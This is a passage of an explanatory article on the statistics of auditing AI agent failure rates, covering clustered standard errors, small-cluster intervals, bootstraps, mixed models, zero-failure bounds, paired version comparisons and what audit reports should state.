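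### What one heavy user contributes

User 10 accounts for a third of the sessions, 70% of the failures and 85% of the sum of squares. Without that user, the pooled rate would be 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. Leaving out any other single user instead would give a rate between 16.1% and 18.2%.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns investigators to be suspicious of results that depend on very few clusters. This can happen even when the clusters are similar in size. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) re-examines an experiment on retail prices in 72 local markets, with 20 to 55 observations in each. Dropping a single market could move the estimated effect from −0.0147 to as low as −0.0176 or as high as −0.0107.

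The same leave-one-out rates provide another standard error, the *jackknife*:

$$SE_{\text{jack}} = \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_i (r_{(i)} - r)^2}$$

where *r₍ᵢ₎* is the pooled rate without user *i*. For the ten users it is 9.1 points. The gap between 9.1 and 7.0 is a warning that the straight-line approximation is poor when one user has this much influence, and that even the interval of 0.8% to 32.5% may be too narrow.

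User 10 may have been unlucky. A user with 20 sessions and a true failure rate of 16.7% would have seven or more failures about 4% of the time. Analysis of variance, which earlier gave the pilot's intraclass correlation (ICC), gives an ICC of almost zero here. With that ICC, the design effect would be 1.0, which means no correction. The two answers differ because the ICC formula assumes that heavy and light users have the same average failure rate. With ten users, the auditor can't tell which answer is right, so the larger standard error is safer.

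The auditor should keep user 10 in the data, because the seven failures happened, but report the rate both with and without that user. The auditor should also read the seven sessions for a common cause. The next audit could put heavy users in a separate stratum and sample more of them.

### Clustered errors in model evaluations

Researchers who test AI models adopted this correction later than companies that test websites. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Using Anthropic's models, Miller compared them with standard errors that ignored the groups:

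| Test | What the groups are | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions on one passage | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | one math question in many languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | questions on one passage | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but their design effects differ widely, so an auditor can't guess the correction from the kind of grouping. Miller's formula is close to the one above but lacks the *k*/(*k* − 1) factor, so it gives 6.7 points for the ten users instead of 7.0. Miller uses it with the multiplier of 1.96.

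That is harmless with many clusters. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) simulated 10,000 records in clusters of up to 100. Intervals with a clustered standard error contained the true value the intended 95% of the time, and intervals that ignored the clusters did so less often.

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the multiplier of 1.96 only in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied to Miller with simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals also fell short of their nominal coverage when questions came in groups.

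Bowyer and colleagues got the right coverage from a Bayesian model. The model starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for the overall rate and the strength of clustering, and updates it with the results. Their prior suits an agent audit badly because it gives only about a 2% chance to an ICC below 0.2, and the pilot's estimates were 0.10 and 0.20. An auditor who uses the model should choose a prior that fits similar logs. The model also assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its success rate, which may be false for heavy users.

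### Intervals for a small number of users

The *Wilson interval* is a simpler remedy. The ordinary interval uses the observed rate to estimate how much samples vary. The Wilson interval instead includes each possible true rate that is compatible with the data, given how much samples would vary if that rate were correct. It therefore never extends below zero.

To use it with clustered data, Anglin first reduces the number of sessions twice, once for the design effect and once for the small number of users:

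$$n^* = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}\left(\frac{1.96}{t}\right)^2 = \frac{60}{2.12}\left(\frac{1.96}{2.26}\right)^2 \approx 21.3$$

The interval is then

$$\frac{n^*r + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{n^*r(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n^* + z^2}$$

with *z* equal to 1.96. For the ten users it runs from about 6% to 37%.

The *cluster bootstrap* avoids formulas. A computer draws ten users from the sample with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the sessions of each user drawn. It calculates the pooled rate, repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method. A bootstrap that draws single sessions wrongly treats sessions from the same user as independent, as the simple formula does.

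For the ten users, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of about 3% to 27%. User 10 is missing from 35% of the resamples, and those have much lower rates. The interval is narrower than the one from the *t* distribution because the bootstrap does not adjust for there being only ten users.

The *hierarchical bootstrap* draws users in the same way, then redraws sessions within each user. Its intervals are wider because each user's observed failures already include some random variation and the second draw adds more. For the ten users, it would raise the bootstrap's standard error from about 6.6 to 8.0 points.

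| Method | 95% interval for the ten users |
|---|---|
| Sessions treated as independent | 7% to 26% |
| Cluster bootstrap | about 3% to 27% |
| Cluster formula with *t* multiplier | 1% to 33% |
| Wilson interval with reduced sample size | 6% to 37% |

Anglin's June 2026 simulations also show which of these methods can be trusted. They used a classifier that was right 90% of the time and an ICC of about 0.1. From a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each, Anglin drew 1,000 samples of each size, from 5 to 50 people, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Estimating the failure rate of an agent that fails in 10% of sessions is the same statistical problem.

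With about 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. For samples of 20 people, the corrected methods did much better:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, corrected for design effect only | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, corrected for design effect and number of people | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an artificial extra person | 91.7% |
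| Hierarchical bootstrap with an artificial extra person | 94.7% |

The *Agresti–Coull interval* is a simplified version of Wilson's, and the two performed about equally well in these simulations when Anglin applied both corrections. Adding an artificial person with one success and one failure to the sample stops the cluster bootstrap from giving a misleadingly narrow range when nearly every real outcome is the same. Without this addition, the bootstrap's coverage was below 90% for samples of fewer than 20 people.

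The best method also depends on the number of texts per person. With about three texts each, the cluster bootstrap with the artificial person had coverage close to 95%, and the hierarchical version gave wider intervals than necessary. Anglin recommends the non-hierarchical version for such data, and a Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval with both corrections when people contribute more texts.

Anglin also drew texts directly from the whole population instead of drawing people first. Uncorrected intervals then had about 95% coverage across a range of ICCs. This supports the earlier advice that an auditor who draws sessions one by one doesn't need to correct for users when describing that month's log.

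The main simulations used one average accuracy and one ICC, and people with more texts were no easier or harder to classify. In the ten-user audit, by contrast, user 10 has both the most sessions and the highest failure rate. The Wilson interval accounts for this because the design effect was calculated from users' totals, as above. Using the ICC of zero would have narrowed the interval to about 8% to 30%.

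### When there are only a few clusters

Two or three organizations are too few for an audit to measure how much organizations differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Public results show which tasks each of 129 AI systems solved, so Qiu could draw small samples of tasks and compare a system's score on each sample with its score on all 500.

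Intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the full score only 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one. Resampling a single repository gives the same data every time, so the interval has no width.

Qiu borrows the ICC from earlier systems' results, calculates the ordinary interval, and multiplies its width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 94% or 95%, even for samples from one repository. Auditors can do the same with ICCs from earlier months, and each full audit provides an ICC estimate for the next one.

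The borrowed estimate must come from enough clusters. In a separate test with math problems built from templates, Qiu used pilots of different sizes to predict how much concentrating a sample would increase its error. Predictions from pilots with 6 source questions were off by −38% to +20%, and those from pilots with 15 to 24 were off by −12% to +16%. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources, with several problems from each.

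A borrowed ICC may also be wrong for a new version of an agent. Among the 129 systems, the ICC for repositories mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, these values give design effects from 1.1 to 2.4, so an auditor should calculate the interval with both a low and a high ICC. A wider interval does not correct bias. Drawing repositories with equal probability lowered Qiu's average scores by 3 to 4 points because it gave small repositories too much weight.

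### Mixed models and the typical user

A *mixed model* estimates every user's failure rate at once and treats the users as draws from a wider population. For yes-or-no outcomes it usually works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + b_i$$

Here *μ* is the same for everyone and *bᵢ* is user *i*'s departure from it, with an average of zero.

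Software for these models reports *μ*, which converts to the failure rate of a typical user, for whom *bᵢ* is zero. This differs from the average rate across all users. If the typical user's rate is 5% and *bᵢ* has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average is about 10%, because users with a high *bᵢ* raise the average by more than users with a low *bᵢ* reduce it.

To report a population rate, the auditor has to average the model's predictions over users, weighting each user by their number of sessions if the question is about sessions.

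Mixed models can still be worth the extra effort. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied them to AI benchmarks for NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages for 22 language models, with narrower intervals. They also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an agent audit, they could similarly separate users for whom the agent persistently fails from users whose results vary.

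The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how the rates vary. For a single headline rate, the formula based on users' totals needs fewer assumptions, and a reader can check it by hand.

### When no failures turn up

If none of the sampled sessions failed, the simple formula gives a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, as though the true rate were known exactly. A bootstrap gives the same result because every resample also contains no failures.

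The solution is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean sample. If sessions are independent and fail with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug researchers call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use when a trial records no cases of some side effect, with *n* as the number of patients. For 300 independent sessions, the bound is 1.0%.

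Suppose the 300 sessions came from 30 users with ten sessions each. With an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 158, so the bound rises to about 1.9%. This bound is conservative. If users' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between people, an exact calculation gives about 1.4%.

The sample cannot supply the ICC, since all 30 users have the same observed rate of zero. The auditor has to assume a value, preferably from an earlier audit of similar failures, and state it:

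| Assumed ICC | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the session failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.30 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The last row needs no assumption about how alike a user's sessions are. It also directly estimates a different quantity, the share of all users who had a failure in the month. If none of 30 randomly drawn users had one, that share is probably below 10%.

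Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 independent trials with no failures to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying an agent that fails 1% of the time. At a design effect of 1.9, that becomes about 570 sessions from 57 users. A clean sample is weaker evidence about rarer failures. Kaur shows that an agent with a 0.1% failure rate is 77% as likely to get through 520 trials without a failure as one with a 0.05% rate, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart.

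The bound also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. The automatic rules in SharpInsight's log caught only a third of the problems. If a check that weak found nothing in 300 independent sessions, the bound on the true rate would be about 3% rather than 1%.

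### Comparing two versions of an agent

A vendor usually wants to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one. If the same users try both, the auditor can compare each user's failure rates on the two versions, which removes much of the variation between users.

Suppose ten users each have 20 sessions with version A and 20 with version B, assigned at random. Across the ten users, version A fails 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 times. Version B, with the users in the same order, fails 0, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 6, 2, 9 and 8 times. The failure rate is 20% for version A and 15% for version B.

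| Calculation | Standard error of the change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 sessions treated as independent | 3.8 points | −12.4 to +2.4 points |
| Clustered by user, but as two separate groups of people | 8.2 points | −22.3 to +12.3 points |
| Each user compared with themselves | 3.4 points | −12.7 to +2.7 points |

The standard error in the middle row is too large because the calculation corrects for users but ignores that the same people used both versions. Users who had the most failures with A also tended to have the most with B, with a correlation of 0.83, and the paired calculation subtracts this shared variation. The first row is close to the right answer only by coincidence. If the new version helped some users and hurt others, the paired standard error could be much larger than 3.8 points.

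When usage is uneven, each user's contribution to the change is

$$u_i = \frac{f_{Bi}-r_B n_{Bi}}{n_B} - \frac{f_{Ai}-r_A n_{Ai}}{n_A} \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_i u_i^2}$$

where the subscripts A and B mark the version. A user who tried only one version contributes only one of the two terms, so the formula also works when the groups partly overlap. Miller gives a similar formula for two models that answer the same clustered questions.

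The paired interval includes zero, so this audit doesn't establish that B is better, but it may still be enough for a decision. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes *noninferiority tests*, which check whether a new model is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. They suit a replacement that has some other advantage, such as a lower cost. In the example, a one-sided 95% limit puts B at most 1.3 points worse than A, so B would pass if the vendor had decided beforehand to tolerate two points. The paper's formulas assume many clusters, none of which dominates the sample, so with ten users the auditor should keep the *t* multiplier.

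How the vendor assigned the versions affects both the error and the meaning of the result. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) notes that assigning whole users to a version calls for a correction for clustering by user. Assigning each session at random allows pairing, but a user whose request fails with A may retry it with B, which then gets a hard job. The auditor can keep retries on the version that handled the first attempt. Comparing November's version with December's gives weaker evidence than either method, because users may have brought different work in December.

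An auditor who compares many versions or many kinds of failure will find some differences by chance. *evalci* adjusts for all the comparisons in an analysis, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out of the report.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a failure rate only with enough detail to see how the auditor sampled and what the rate is per. For the ten-user audit, this fits in a short table:

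| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sampling unit | Users, drawn at random with equal probability |
| Denominator | Sessions |
| Window | 1 to 30 November; users with at least one session |
| Weights | None, because the auditor judged every session of each chosen user |
| Counts | 10 failures in 60 sessions |
| Number of clusters | 10 users |
| Largest cluster | One user with 33% of sessions and 70% of failures |
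| ICC and design effect | ICC about 0 by analysis of variance; design effect 2.1 from users' totals |
| Result | 16.7%, 95% interval 6% to 37% (Wilson, nine degrees of freedom) |
| Without the largest user | 7.5% |

Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. The report should also give the size of the largest cluster, because ten users with six sessions each would support a much firmer estimate than ten users of whom one accounts for most of the sixty sessions. It should include the ICC, which helps other auditors plan their samples, and give its source if the auditor borrowed or assumed it.

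The report also has to name the population the interval describes, such as November's sessions or future customers. Keller and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. The second has a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second.

In early 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

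### Signs of a misleading rate

A reader can often detect an uncorrected interval with a calculator. If an audit sampled users but its margin of error equals 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of sessions, the auditor treated the sessions as independent. For example, the margin in "16.7% ± 9.4 points, from 60 sessions" matches this formula.

A report that gives a large number of records but not the number of users or organizations also deserves suspicion, because 12,000 tool calls could come from 3,000 customers or from three. Some of the records may not be separate events. If an auditor runs an AI judge ten times on each of 60 sessions, the 600 verdicts still cover only 60 sessions. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven AI models judge the same answers ten times each. On the main set of questions,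 ten verdicts on one answer carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

Vague wording is another warning sign. A "user failure rate" for the ten users could be 16.7%, 8.4% or 40%, depending on how it is calculated. A report that gives the share of users affected should also give the time window, and one that says "no failures found" should give an upper bound on the failure rate and describe the check. If a rate has improved since the last report, the reader should look for the raw counts behind both figures, because extra sessions can lower a rate even when the number of failures hasn't fallen.
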